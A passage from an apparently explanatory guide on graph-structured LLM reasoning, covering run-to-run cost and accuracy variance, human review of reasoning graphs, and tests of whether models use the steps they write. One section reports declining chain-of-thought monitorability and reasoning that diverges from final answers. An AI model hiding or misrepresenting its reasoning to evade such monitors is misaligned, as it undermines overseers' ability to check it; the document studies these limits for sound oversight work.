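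The user's control over the size of a run is mostly advisory. A setting suggests how many subagents the model should plan for, but the prompt can override it. The tool normally warns the user if a run schedules more than 25 subagents or looks likely to use more than 1.5 million tokens, and the run continues unless the user stops it. A hard cap on the number of subagents limits the damage from a faulty script.

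Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives three reasons for moving the plan out of the conversation. A model that plans and works in one long context may stop early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It may also be biased toward its own findings when asked to check them, or gradually lose track of the original instructions. A script can prevent the first problem by looping over all 50 items. The article doesn't report how much accuracy improves. It says these workflows often use more tokens and most ordinary coding tasks don't need them.

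OpenAI's interface leaves more to the model during the run. OpenAI's multi-agent documentation explains how developers can let GPT-6 Astra create subagents. Dedicated settings turn delegation on and limit how many subagents can work at once, with a default of six. That limit doesn't cap the total over a run, and developers have to put anything more specific in the written instructions. OpenAI recommends using subagents for independent tasks and keeping dependent steps in the main agent. ARIES had trouble with dependent steps because each merge relied on earlier ones.

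### A procedure for deciding

There isn't enough evidence to set exact thresholds, but a user can settle most cases with a few small tests. The sample sizes below are rough suggestions.

1. **Try the task without a graph.** Run a direct prompt on about 50 typical problems, with several attempts at each if code can recognise a correct answer. On HumanEval, this would have ruled out all three fixed schedules before any tuning.

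2. **Check how regular the task is.** Write down the steps that 20 past problems needed. If one sequence fits nearly all of them, fix it. If a few sequences cover them, write a fixed plan for each and have code or a model sort incoming problems between them. If almost every problem needs a new branch, let the model choose the steps.

3. **Count the merges.** Eight pieces joined in pairs need seven merges, for example. If there are more than a few, put the merging order in the program, even if the model decides how to solve each piece.

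4. **Test the scorer.** Compare its scores with known results for about 50 thoughts. A model that chooses operations uses scores to decide what to repair and when to stop. If code or tests provide reliable scores, the model can direct extra attempts to the pieces that need them. If the scores are often wrong, a fixed number of attempts is safer, because the model might otherwise rewrite good thoughts and leave bad ones alone.

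5. **Test the model as a controller.** Give it the same operations as a simple fixed plan and run both on the same problems with the same total budget, counting votes and other control calls. Keep the fixed plan unless the model's choices clearly improve the results. Repeat the test after changing models, since Llama-3.1-405B could manage short lists and the 70-billion-parameter version couldn't.

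6. **Compare the tuning cost with the number of runs.** If tuning takes T calls, the fixed plan takes f calls per problem and the model-chosen sequence takes m, tuning pays for itself after T/(m − f) problems, provided that m is larger than f and the two are equally accurate. With 2,000 tuning calls, 50 calls per problem for the fixed plan and 70 for the model's choices, the break-even point is 100 problems. For a job of only ten problems, the user would do better to pick the numbers by hand or let the model choose.

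## Predicting accuracy and cost across repeated runs

Break-even figures like these are based on averages, and a single run can differ greatly from them. A user who has to set a budget or rely on an answer may want to predict four things, of which a fixed graph makes at most the first two predictable.

| To predict | Fixed graph | Structure the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the graph | The plan settles it, though different thoughts may survive scoring | Varies within the user's limits |
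| Number of calls | An exact figure, or a range if the plan has a repair rule | Known only up to a cap |
| Money spent | Depends on the length of each reply | Depends on reply length, the number of calls, and how much earlier text each prompt repeats |
| Answer | Can change between runs | Can change between runs |

### Why the number of calls doesn't fix the bill

Reasoning models can write very different amounts of text in response to the same prompt. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent 60 competition mathematics problems to three reasoning models, six times each. On average, the longest reasoning for a problem used 2.6 times as many tokens as the shortest. GPT-5 Mini varied most, with a ratio of 9.7 on one problem, while the ratio for Gemini 3 Flash never exceeded about 2.

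Much of this variation cancels out in a graph with many calls. The average standard deviation in the experiment was 29% of the mean. If each of the 51 calls in the plan for sorting 64 numbers varied that much independently, and their average costs were similar, the standard deviation of the total cost would be 29%/√51, or about 4% of the mean. The real figure would probably be higher, because a long reply can make the next prompt longer.

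Changing the model can affect the cost much more than random variation between runs does, even if the graph stays the same. The listed price of Gemini 3 Flash was 78% lower than that of GPT-5.2, but Chen and colleagues paid 22% more to run Gemini on the same nine sets of tasks because it generated far more reasoning.

When the model also decides how many steps to take, some runs can cost far more than others. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models worked as coding agents, each attempting 500 real software problems four times. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, but some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same problem.

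One reason is that these agents send the whole history back to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, a run of 20 steps uses 210,000 input tokens in total, and a run of 40 steps uses 820,000. Doubling the steps nearly quadruples the input, although providers may charge less for text the model has recently processed. In a typical fixed graph, by contrast, each prompt contains only the thoughts that step needs.

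Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off, and the expensive runs contained more repeated views and edits of the same files. The models also predicted their own token use poorly. Their estimates had a correlation of at most 0.39 with the actual number of tokens, and every model underestimated.

A program can improve its forecast by updating it during the run. *TokenCast* (2026) estimates the remaining cost from the number of calls and the growth of the input, without querying a language model. With such a forecast, a user could stop a run before it exceeds the budget.

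### Ten strategies, 30 runs each

*ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measures how much scores and costs vary across repeated runs of the same set-up. The current version compares ten reasoning strategies on six tasks, with 30 runs of each combination. Each run covers a whole test set of 50 to 109 problems. The tasks are the Game of 24, Python programming, questions that combine several facts, college science, Shakespearean sonnets, and a very hard general test called Humanity's Last Exam. All ten strategies use GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model without built-in reasoning.

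The study's "run noise" measures how much repeated runs of a strategy differ. The study first converts each score to its distance from the task's average, in standard deviations, so that tasks with widely spread scores don't dominate. Run noise is the variance of these values over a strategy's 30 runs, averaged over the tasks. It would be 0 if every run of a strategy got the same score. The study calculates the noise in costs the same way. A separate measure, "global noise", shows how much a strategy's results vary between tasks.

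The published quality figures seem to use some further scaling, because their average over all ten strategies is 3.2, and by this definition it could not be much above 1. Readers can therefore use the figures to rank strategies within a column, but can't compare a quality noise of 1.86 with a cost noise of 0.44. The last column of the table is easier to interpret, since it gives the typical difference between a run's cost and the average cost as a percentage.

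| Strategy | Average quality (0 to 1) | Quality noise | Cost noise | Typical cost deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of Thoughts | 0.34 | 1.86 | 0.44 | 1.9% |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth-first | 0.41 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 4.6% |
| Self-consistency | 0.23 | 8.11 | 0.35 | 0.8% |
| ReAct | 0.30 | 4.11 | 0.76 | 10.1% |

Strategies with predictable costs did not always produce consistent answers. Self-consistency, which takes a vote among separate chains, varied the least in cost of all ten strategies but the most in quality. Fixing the number of chains makes the cost predictable, but the result of the vote can still change from run to run. Graph of Thoughts had steadier costs than the tree strategy, but its scores were lower on average and varied more.

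As one would expect, cost was less predictable the more the model controlled the steps. ReAct, where the model picks every action, had the least predictable cost of the four strategies. But the strategies also differ in their prompts, number of calls and methods of choosing an answer, and a run of Graph of Thoughts cost about eight times as much as a run of ReAct. Isolating the effect of control would require comparing a fixed plan with one the model chooses, using the same operations, prompts, scorer and budget.

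When Potatmitis and colleagues rewrote the prompts and fixed the code that reads the replies, Graph of Thoughts' score rose from 0.34 to 0.42 and self-consistency's from 0.23 to 0.41. Most of the original gap therefore came from unclear instructions or replies the code could not read, rather than the structure of the reasoning.

The five strategies that search or merge all had lower quality noise (1.20 to 2.56) than the five that don't (2.71 to 8.11). This doesn't fit the study's statement that search increases run noise. Depth-first Tree of Thoughts is in the lower-noise group, but its low noise is weak evidence of reliability because it scored only 0.09, and a strategy that nearly always fails has little room to vary.

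Scores on whole test sets also hide variation that matters to someone with a single problem. If one answer changes from right to wrong and another from wrong to right, the total stays the same. In an analysis of scores on individual problems, differences between whole runs explained only 1.2% of the variance. Another 24.8% remained unexplained after the analysis accounted for the task, the strategy, the problem and the number of tokens. Much of that remainder probably comes from individual answers changing from run to run.

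The study also counts "joint failures", runs with below-median quality and above-median cost. Graph of Thoughts had the highest rate at 43.3%, compared with 23.3% for the breadth-first tree and 11.1% for self-consistency. This mostly reflects its high cost and middling scores rather than erratic behaviour. Its rate fell to zero under stricter thresholds, which compared quality with direct prompting and cost with the most expensive strategy.

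### What makes the answers vary

Potatmitis and colleagues tested three strategies, including ReAct and the breadth-first tree, at three temperatures. They found about as much variation between runs at temperature zero as at 0.7, and in some cases more, even though a model at temperature zero should always pick the most likely next token.

Repeated runs at temperature zero can still differ, because computers round their results and the order of additions can change a sum. If a computer kept only three significant digits, 1000 + 4 would round to 1000, and adding another 4 would still give 1000. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1000 + 8 would round to 1010. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces differences between supposedly identical runs to this effect. The order can depend on how many other requests a server is processing. When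 two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can reverse their ranking.

Everything a model writes after a token builds on that token, so one different token can change the result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero on the same change to Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical, then one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". In the "Let me search" run, the model looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the other run, it searched a whole directory and made the change correctly.

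Across 60,000 runs covering three models and two agent programs, the share of problems solved in a single pass through 500 tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical repeats. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this variation, and it lowered the share DeepSWE-preview solved from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4%.

Clearer prompts and better parsing raised the average quality of all ten strategies in ReasonBENCH, but scores still varied about as much between runs. These fixes correct bias, meaning errors that shift the score in the same direction every time.

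In the Game of 24, Potamitis and colleagues replaced the usual ratings of intermediate positions with exact ones and left the search procedure unchanged. Average quality rose and results varied less between runs for all three search strategies they tested. A wrong rating can send two runs down different branches even if the model proposed the same thoughts in both, so a user who wants steadier results from a graph should improve the scorer before adjusting the temperature.

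More reasoning effort increased the number of tokens without reliably improving quality or reducing its variation. Larger models from the same family did improve both. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, report the opposite about size, finding that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Part of the disagreement may come from how they measure consistent outcomes. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, their score is

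(2p − 1)²,

which is 0 when p is 0.5 and 1 when p is either 1 or 0. A weak model that fails a task every time therefore gets full marks for consistency on it.

### A reliability calculation for sorting 32 numbers

For some tasks, a user can estimate in advance how often a fixed graph will succeed. Gimenes and colleagues used fixed schedules to sort lists of 32 numbers and measured how often each operation succeeded. Sorting a piece succeeded 57% of the time, merging 60%, and repairing a faulty list 12%.

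Suppose that code splits the list into two halves, and that the model sorts each half once and merges the results once. All three calls have to succeed, so the chance of a correct list is

0.57 × 0.57 × 0.60 ≈ 0.19.

Now suppose the model makes a attempts at each step, and a perfect scorer passes on a correct list whenever there is one. The chance becomes

(1 − 0.43ᵃ)² × (1 − 0.40ᵃ).

The alternative in the last column uses the same number of calls to make *a* complete runs of three calls each and checks only the finished lists.

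| Attempts per step | Calls | Success, scoring every step | Success, checking only finished lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.96 | 0.66 |

With 15 calls, scoring every step raises the success rate from 0.66 to 0.96, because the program can keep a correct left half when the right half is wrong. The gain depends entirely on the scorer. If the program picked one of the five attempts at random at each step, the success rate would still be 0.19 after 15 calls. If the scorer picked a correct list 90% of the time when one was available, the rate would be about 0.70.

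Like Riesen and von Niederhäusern's simulator, the calculation assumes that all attempts are independent, which is optimistic. Suppose half of the short lists are easy, with a success rate of 94%, and the other half are hard, with a rate of 20%. The average is still 57%, but the chance that at least one of five attempts at a hard list succeeds is only 67%, and the success rate of the whole graph falls from 96% to about 69%.

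It also assumes a two-way split and that the 60% merge rate applies to correct halves. If the 60% includes merges of faulty halves, the rate for correct halves would be higher.

Additional calls are probably better used to redo a merge than to repair a bad one. Another merge of two correct halves has a 60% chance of success, while a repair attempt has a 12% chance. The repair rate was similar in the printed run of Graph of Thoughts with GPT-3.5, where one attempt in ten succeeded.

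Stopping each step as soon as the scorer finds a correct list, much as DGoT does with its threshold, would keep the success rate at 0.96 and reduce the average number of calls from 15 to about five. A single run could still take all 15 calls.

### How to test a system with repeated runs

Measured success rates for each step are rarely available, so most users will have to run the whole system repeatedly. The following protocol works for fixed and model-generated graphs.

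1. Record the exact model version, prompts, effort level, limits and scoring code, and keep them the same throughout. Spread the runs over several days, as Chen and colleagues did, so that the results include any variation from day to day. Turn off the reuse of stored replies, or the repeats will be copies.

2. Take about 50 typical problems and run each five times. Rabanser and colleagues also use five runs per task. For the 51-call sorting plan, this comes to 12,750 calls, or about $25 at 0.2 cents per call.

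3. For every run, save the number of thoughts, the number of calls, the tokens, the cost, the time and the score. Report the median, the 10th and 90th percentiles and the maximum of each, because a few very long runs can raise an average without showing up in a typical result.

4. If the model chooses the structure, compare the order of operations too. One way is to count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence into another's, then divide by the length of the longer sequence. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but were less consistent about their order. In a graph, a late merge can use different thoughts from an early one, so a count of operations alone would miss the change.

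5. Count how many problems the system solved in all five runs, in some, and in none. In one set-up that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average attempt. It would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% matters if code can recognise a correct answer, and the 15.5% if every answer has to be right without checking.

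6. List the worst cases separately: the most expensive run, the lowest score, the runs that hit a limit, and those that were both expensive and wrong. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, since good behaviour in 99% of runs can hide a catastrophe in the other 1%.

A failure that occurs independently in 1% of runs has about an 8% chance of never appearing in 250 runs. Running one problem five times also gives the user less information about new problems than running five different problems once each. For finding rare but serious failures, adding more problems is better than adding more repeats.

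Comparing two systems takes more data than describing one. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with 500 tasks and typical variation between runs, detecting a difference of two percentage points takes about nine runs of each system, and detecting a difference of one point takes 36. Even with that many runs, there is a 20% chance of missing a real difference. Scores on 50 problems vary about three times as much as scores on 500, so detecting a ten-point difference would take about four runs of each system, and a five-point difference about 15. Solving two more problems out of 50 in a single run is therefore no reason to prefer a fixed plan to a sequence the model chooses.

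## Using the graph to check and intervene in the reasoning

A user can estimate how often a system fails by running it repeatedly, but to find out why a particular answer is wrong, they have to read the record of the run that produced it.

### What the record contains

For each thought, a useful log records the text, the operation that produced it, the thoughts included in its prompt, its score, and what the program did with it. The table shows such a log for a run on the list 1 6 4 0 3 4 6 7, in which the model made two attempts at the left half.

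| Thought | Text | Made by | Direct inputs | Mistakes | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left half | 1 6 4 0 | Split | Original list | – | Sent for sorting |
| Right half | 3 4 6 7 | Split | Original list | – | Sent for sorting |
| Sorted left, A | 0 1 4 6 | Sort | Left half | 0 | Kept |
| Sorted left, B | 0 1 6 | Sort | Left half | 1 | Dropped |
| Sorted right | 3 4 6 7 | Sort | Right half | 0 | Kept |
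| Answer | 0 1 3 4 6 6 7 | Merge | Sorted left A, sorted right | 1 | Returned to the user |

The answer is missing a 4. Both lists in the merge prompt were correct and each contained a 4, so the merge lost one. A reviewer who saw only the original list and the answer couldn't tell whether the split, a sort or the merge caused the error.

The reviewer can also use the inputs column to decide what to skip. In the 51-call plan for sorting 64 numbers, someone tracing a mistake can start with the 11 thoughts that have a path to the answer, and check the other 44 only to see whether the scorer dropped something better.

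Existing software already keeps most of these columns, but the full text of every prompt is worth adding, because the list of inputs leaves out the instructions and examples. Once people can edit thoughts, each thought's author is also worth recording. *Vis-CoT*, an interface for correcting a model's reasoning, marks any step that a person adds as user-provided.

### Where a person can step in

A program can pause after any operation so that a person can approve the new thoughts, edit them, discard them or end the run. Scoring steps are a natural place to pause because Besta and colleagues' design allows a human to assign the scores.

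Correcting a step means redoing less work in a graph than in a chain. If a person corrects the sorted left half of a list, the program has to rerun the merge but can keep the sorted right half. In a chain, the model has to rewrite everything after the corrected step.

Pausing is most useful where finding an error late would waste the most work. In the 51-call plan, a number lost in the split spoils the other 50 calls, while an error in the last merge spoils ten. It therefore makes sense for a reviewer or a few lines of code to quickly compare the four short lists with the original before any sorting starts.

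*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, an interface that turns a model's reasoning into an editable tree. An early prototype stopped at every node, which demanded too much attention from users. In the finished version, a language model flags the thoughts that depend on something only the user knows, such as a travel budget, and the interface pauses only there. It also skips questions that closely resemble earlier ones. This makes the interface usable, but it lets a model choose which assumptions the user is asked about.

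*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) gives the user three operations. Flagging marks a step as wrong and leaves it in place. Pruning deletes a step and everything that follows from it. Grafting adds a step the user has written, and the model continues from there.

In their example, a farmer with 15 cows and 23 chickens sells 6 cows and buys 8 chickens, and the model must count the legs now on the farm. It correctly reached 36 + 62 = 98, then added two legs for the farmer. The user pruned that step, leaving 98 as the answer. Pruning is less precise in a graph with merges. If two halves of a list have been merged, deleting a bad left half would also delete the merged list, even if the right half was fine, so the program needs to redo the merge with a new left half.

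### Approving a plan and approving a structure as it appears

A person can review a fixed graph before the first model call. Working through a small example by hand would have exposed the faulty plan for set intersection. The reviewer can also see which text will go into each prompt. Because the plan doesn't change between runs, the reviewer only has to approve it once.

With a model-generated graph, a person can approve the permitted operations, the prompts and the numerical limits in advance, but not the structure. In Adaptive Graph of Thoughts, a reviewer could sensibly pause the process after the model proposes a layer of thoughts and before it answers them. Under the published limits, the reviewer would have at most three thoughts to read and could consider what is missing. In the quasar example, a physicist could have added a question about which spectral line caused the peak.

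Fricke and colleagues' software falls between the two. A person can approve the planned operations, but a running operation may rewrite some of them, leaving the approval out of date. The program could save the approved plan and pause whenever the current plan differs from it.

### What the graph leaves out

An edge records that the program gave the model a piece of text, but that text may not have affected the reply. Besta and colleagues allow for this by defining volume as the number of thoughts that could have contributed to a given thought.

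A run can also follow a sensible plan exactly and still produce poor content, as the contract-merging run did.

Commercial interfaces also hide much of the reasoning that happens within a single node. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) acknowledges that there are legitimate reasons to keep this reasoning private, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information.

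They argue that reading a model's reasoning is useful for oversight only if five conditions hold:

1. The model writes its reasoning out, and needs to do so for hard problems.
2. People can read the text.
3. The text matches the computation that the model performed.
4. A monitor that reads it catches harmful behaviour.
5. The monitor does better with the reasoning than it would by watching the model's actions alone.

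A person reviewing a graph also needs the written reasoning to be understandable, complete, and true to the process that produced the answer. In late 2025 the outlook was fairly good. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate whether a person could follow the written reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well on both. These ratings don't test the third condition, because a clear and complete argument may still differ from the process that produced the answer.

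Developers' reports from autumn 2026 are less encouraging. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's finding of "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, which can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning was still legible. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

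An external graph still records the input and output of each model call, but as models do more of the reasoning within a call, that record covers a smaller share of it.

### Do models use the steps they write?

Written reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers usually change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes with it.

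In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They compared ordinary chain-of-thought prompting with two ways of splitting a question into sub-questions. The model either wrote all the sub-questions and answers in a single reply or answered each sub-question in a separate prompt, as in a small graph of thoughts.

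The researchers planted a mistake in one step, had the model rewrite the later steps, and checked whether the final answer changed. In a separate test, they suggested a wrong answer in the user's message.

| | Chain | Sub-questions in one reply | Sub-questions in separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
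| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Separate prompts made the answer depend more on the written steps. They also kept the user's suggestion away from the sub-questions, but accuracy fell by about four points. Writing the sub-questions in a single reply protected against the suggestion less than an ordinary chain did, so that protection came from separating the prompts, not from using sub-questions. One weakness of the planted-mistake test is that a model that notices the mistake and recovers looks less faithful than one that repeats it. The study also covers only one model, which is now very old.

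Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested whether the final answer changes accordingly when someone edits an intermediate result, as a reviewer would expect. They chose tasks where the intermediate result determines the final answer. To grade a chemistry answer, for example, the model fills in a true-or-false rubric and then gives a score that must equal the weighted sum of the items, so each edited rubric has exactly one correct score.

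Before any edit, many of the 12 open models looked consistent. When Qwen3-235B, the largest, predicted the output of short programs, its prediction matched its own step-by-step trace of the variables 74% of the time. After the researchers changed a value in the trace, the prediction matched the new trace only 17% of the time. The program was still in the prompt, so the model could work out the output from that instead.

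Requiring the answer to match both before and after the edit lowered the models' average scores by about 18 points in grading and 24 points in both fact-checking and program tracing. The drop was only 7 points for questions about tables, where most models were already inconsistent.

Models also followed corrections less often than they followed planted errors, which is a problem for reviewers because most of their edits are corrections. Some of this difference may arise because only steps the model got wrong need correcting, and the problems where that happens are probably harder.

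Telling the model that the edited step takes priority didn't reliably help. In fact-checking, the strongest wording lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 31% to 21%. Having a program calculate the result from the edited structure helped much more. The model only had to pass the structure to the program, and the gap fell below 3 points in most cases. Somov and colleagues turned off the Qwen models' reasoning mode and didn't test any closed models, so newer reasoning models may behave differently.

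Both studies suggest leaving out of each prompt anything the step doesn't need, and doing the last calculation in code where possible. The drawback is that the model may lose information it could use to check its work. For example, including the original list in a merge prompt lets the model check its counts, but also lets it ignore the sorted halves, including any that a person has corrected.

A reasoning model's answer doesn't always match its written reasoning. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, inserted flawed arguments at the start of the reasoning of 12 open models, using a set of 7,186 problems. Another model then judged faithfulness by checking whether the reasoning and the answer agreed, and whether the flawed argument had any effect. The outputs failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly because the reasoning supported one conclusion and the answer gave another without explaining why. Accuracy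 didn't predict faithfulness once the analysis accounted for the model and the task. The failure rate may be somewhat too high because, by the published definition, a model appears to fail if it points out the flaw and keeps its original conclusion, which is what a user would want.

A reader can't easily tell which steps matter, either. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models solve mathematics problems, then restarted each solution 50 times from every step to measure how that step changed the chance of reaching the same answer. One geometry solution contained two nearly identical remarks that the model might have made an error. One had no effect, while the other led the model to a wrong sign and raised the chance of its final, correct answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged the steps from their text alone did better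 than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best result the measurements allowed.

### Altering a node and rerunning the rest

Users can run a similar test on their own graphs, even with closed models, because the thoughts are ordinary text in their prompts. By contrast, Han and colleagues found that the interfaces of closed models make it hard to edit the reasoning inside a call.

One question in the 2023 study is whether The Shins formed before Paramore. In a small graph, the thoughts "1996" for The Shins and "2004" for Paramore merge into the answer "yes".

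1. Predict the result before changing anything. If The Shins had formed in 2010, the answer should be "no".
2. Copy the record and change 1996 to 2010 in the copy.
3. Keep every thought that doesn't depend on the altered one, here the date for Paramore. In a graph with scoring, keep the original choice of which thoughts move on as well. Otherwise the scorer might drop the altered thought, and the test would show nothing about the merge.
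4. Rerun all the descendants of the altered thought, with stored replies turned off. Here the only descendant is the answer.
5. Do this ten times, and rerun the same step ten times without the alteration, since answers can vary between runs anyway.
6. Make a harmless change too, such as 1996 to 1997, which should leave the answer at "yes".

If the model answers "no" in nine of ten runs with the altered graph and in none of ten with the original, chance is not a plausible explanation. Three "no" answers against none would be much weaker evidence, because even if the alteration had no effect, all three would fall in the altered group about one time in ten.

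| Result | What it proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes as predicted, and the harmless change has no effect | The content of this thought affects the answer, with this model and these prompts | Whether the thought is true, and what else affects the answer |
| The answer stays the same | The altered text did not decide the answer | Whether the model noticed the error, or had the right date from another source |
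| The answer changes, but not as predicted | The alteration had an effect | Whether the model uses the thought as the plan intends |
| The harmless change also changes the answer | The answer is sensitive to small changes in the text | Whether the content matters |
| The unaltered graph gives mixed answers | The step is unstable | Any small effect of the thought |

An unchanged answer needs the most careful interpretation. The model may use the date The Shins formed from its training data and ignore the one in its prompt. Replacing the bands with invented ones would rule this out and show whether the model can use the thought at all. An answer can also stay the same because the model was already likely to reach it. In 61% of solutions by the smallest model in Du and colleagues' study, with its reasoning mode on, the model was more likely than not to get the right answer at every step, including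 the first. Altering one step in such a solution may not change the answer, even if the model used that step.

Whether the model *should* follow an altered thought depends on who was right. If the model had written 2010 by mistake, ignoring that date would keep the answer correct, but ignoring a date that a person had entered as a correction would make the edit pointless. The user can ensure that the edit takes effect by having code compare the two dates, and anyone can confirm this by reading the code.

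The test is affordable in most graphs. In the 51-call plan, altering one sorted short list means rerunning two merges, which takes 20 calls. Ten repeats with the alteration and ten without take 400 calls, which cost about 80 cents at 0.2 cents each. It makes sense to test several thoughts, since the text is a poor guide to which ones matter.

### What people do with a graph in front of them

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured whether a graph helps people find errors. They randomly assigned 125 students to one of four formats: plain text, interactive text, interactive code or an interactive graph. Each student judged ten solutions to school mathematics problems and had to point out the faulty step in any they rejected.

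| | Plain text | Interactive graph |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step found | 66.1% | 85.2% |
| Time per solution | 64.7 seconds | 57.9 seconds |

Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected all of them would have scored 90% on verdicts, more than the average with any format. The figures for finding the faulty step are better evidence because guessing helps much less there. They still don't show that the graph itself caused the improvement, because all three interactive formats beat plain text, did not differ significantly from one another, and shared features such as coloured variables and a summary of the problem. The difference in time wasn't significant. The paper also prints the same test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is probably a copying error.

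The Hippo study covered decisions with no correct answer, such as whether to take over a parent's finances. Each of its 16 participants used the tree and a plain version of the reasoning, and could edit both. On a scale of 1 to 7, the tree raised their sense of control from 4.19 to 5.75 and their awareness of the model's assumptions from 4.69 to 6.25.

Participants rarely changed the tree unless the program stopped and asked them something. One said of the plain version, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." The tree also did not reliably make people more careful. Seven were more cautious about the final response than with the plain version, seven were less cautious, and two felt the same. One of the less cautious participants trusted the response more after working on the reasoning.

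The largest reported gains come from Vis-CoT, in a study with 24 participants and Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model. Accuracy was 91.7% on school mathematics and 92% on planning tasks, compared with 74.8% and 68% for people who could only accept a solution or request a new one. Trust in the system rose from 2.8 to 4.6 out of 5.

These results are weak evidence for graphs. The study didn't test people solving the problems without the model, so their own ability may explain much of the gain. Most adults can see that the farmer's legs don't belong in the total. Pather and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on users recognising errors and that users could steer the model toward a wrong answer they already believed. The paper's reference list also gets several author names wrong in its entries for *Tree of Thoughts* and *Graph of Thoughts*, which lowers confidence in the rest of the paper.

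### Real checks and false assurance

Supporters of user-set structure argue that it lets a person approve the plan, then inspect and correct each piece before anything builds on it. Sceptics reply that the model still writes all the content, and that neat boxes and arrows make people trust that content more than they should.

The case for structure is strongest when a reviewer can check a thought without relying on the model's account of it. A reviewer can check a sorted half of a list, a date, a total, or a program with good tests this way, whatever went on inside the model. A user's plan creates these small checkable pieces, and separate prompts can keep unwanted text away from them. A long chain in a single reply offers far fewer places to check or isolate a step.

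The sceptics are right about thoughts that are judgements, such as the rating of a contract or the choice of a promising plan. For these, a graph gives the reviewer more to read but no better way to tell good content from bad. Vis-CoT measured how much people trusted the system but not whether they trusted it only when it was right, so the rise in trust doesn't settle the disagreement.

A model-generated graph is harder to review because the reviewer has to judge an unfamiliar structure as well as its contents, often while the run is paused. Saving a structure that works and reusing it as a fixed graph means the structure needs careful review only once.

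### Checklist for a fixed graph

**Before the run**

- Work through the plan by hand on a small problem, assuming the model makes no mistakes. If the answer is wrong, the plan is at fault.
- Read every prompt template. Remove any input that the step doesn't need.
- Move sums, comparisons and other exact calculations into code.
- Put a check after the split and before any step that would be expensive to repeat.

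**After the run**

- Trace back from the answer and read each thought that has a path to it.
- Compare at least one late thought with the original input, in case something went missing at the start.
- Read a few dropped thoughts to see whether the scorer was right.
- Alter the thoughts that the decision seems to rest on, rerun their descendants, and compare the result with a written prediction.

### Checklist for a model-generated graph

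**Before the run**

- Approve the list of operations, the numerical limits, and any tools the model can use.
- Decide what will pause the run, such as a change to a plan that someone has already approved.
- Make sure the program saves every prompt in full, along with the edges the model declares.

**During the run**

- Read the first set of sub-questions before the model answers them, and add any that are missing.
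- Check the inputs to each important merge.
- After correcting a thought, confirm that the next result uses the correction.

**After the run**

- Look for questions that the model raised but never answered.
- Compare the declared edges with the saved prompts to find text the model could have used without declaring it.
- Run the node-alteration test on a thought with a declared edge to the answer, and on one without.
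- Treat the review as covering this run only, because the next one may have a different structure.
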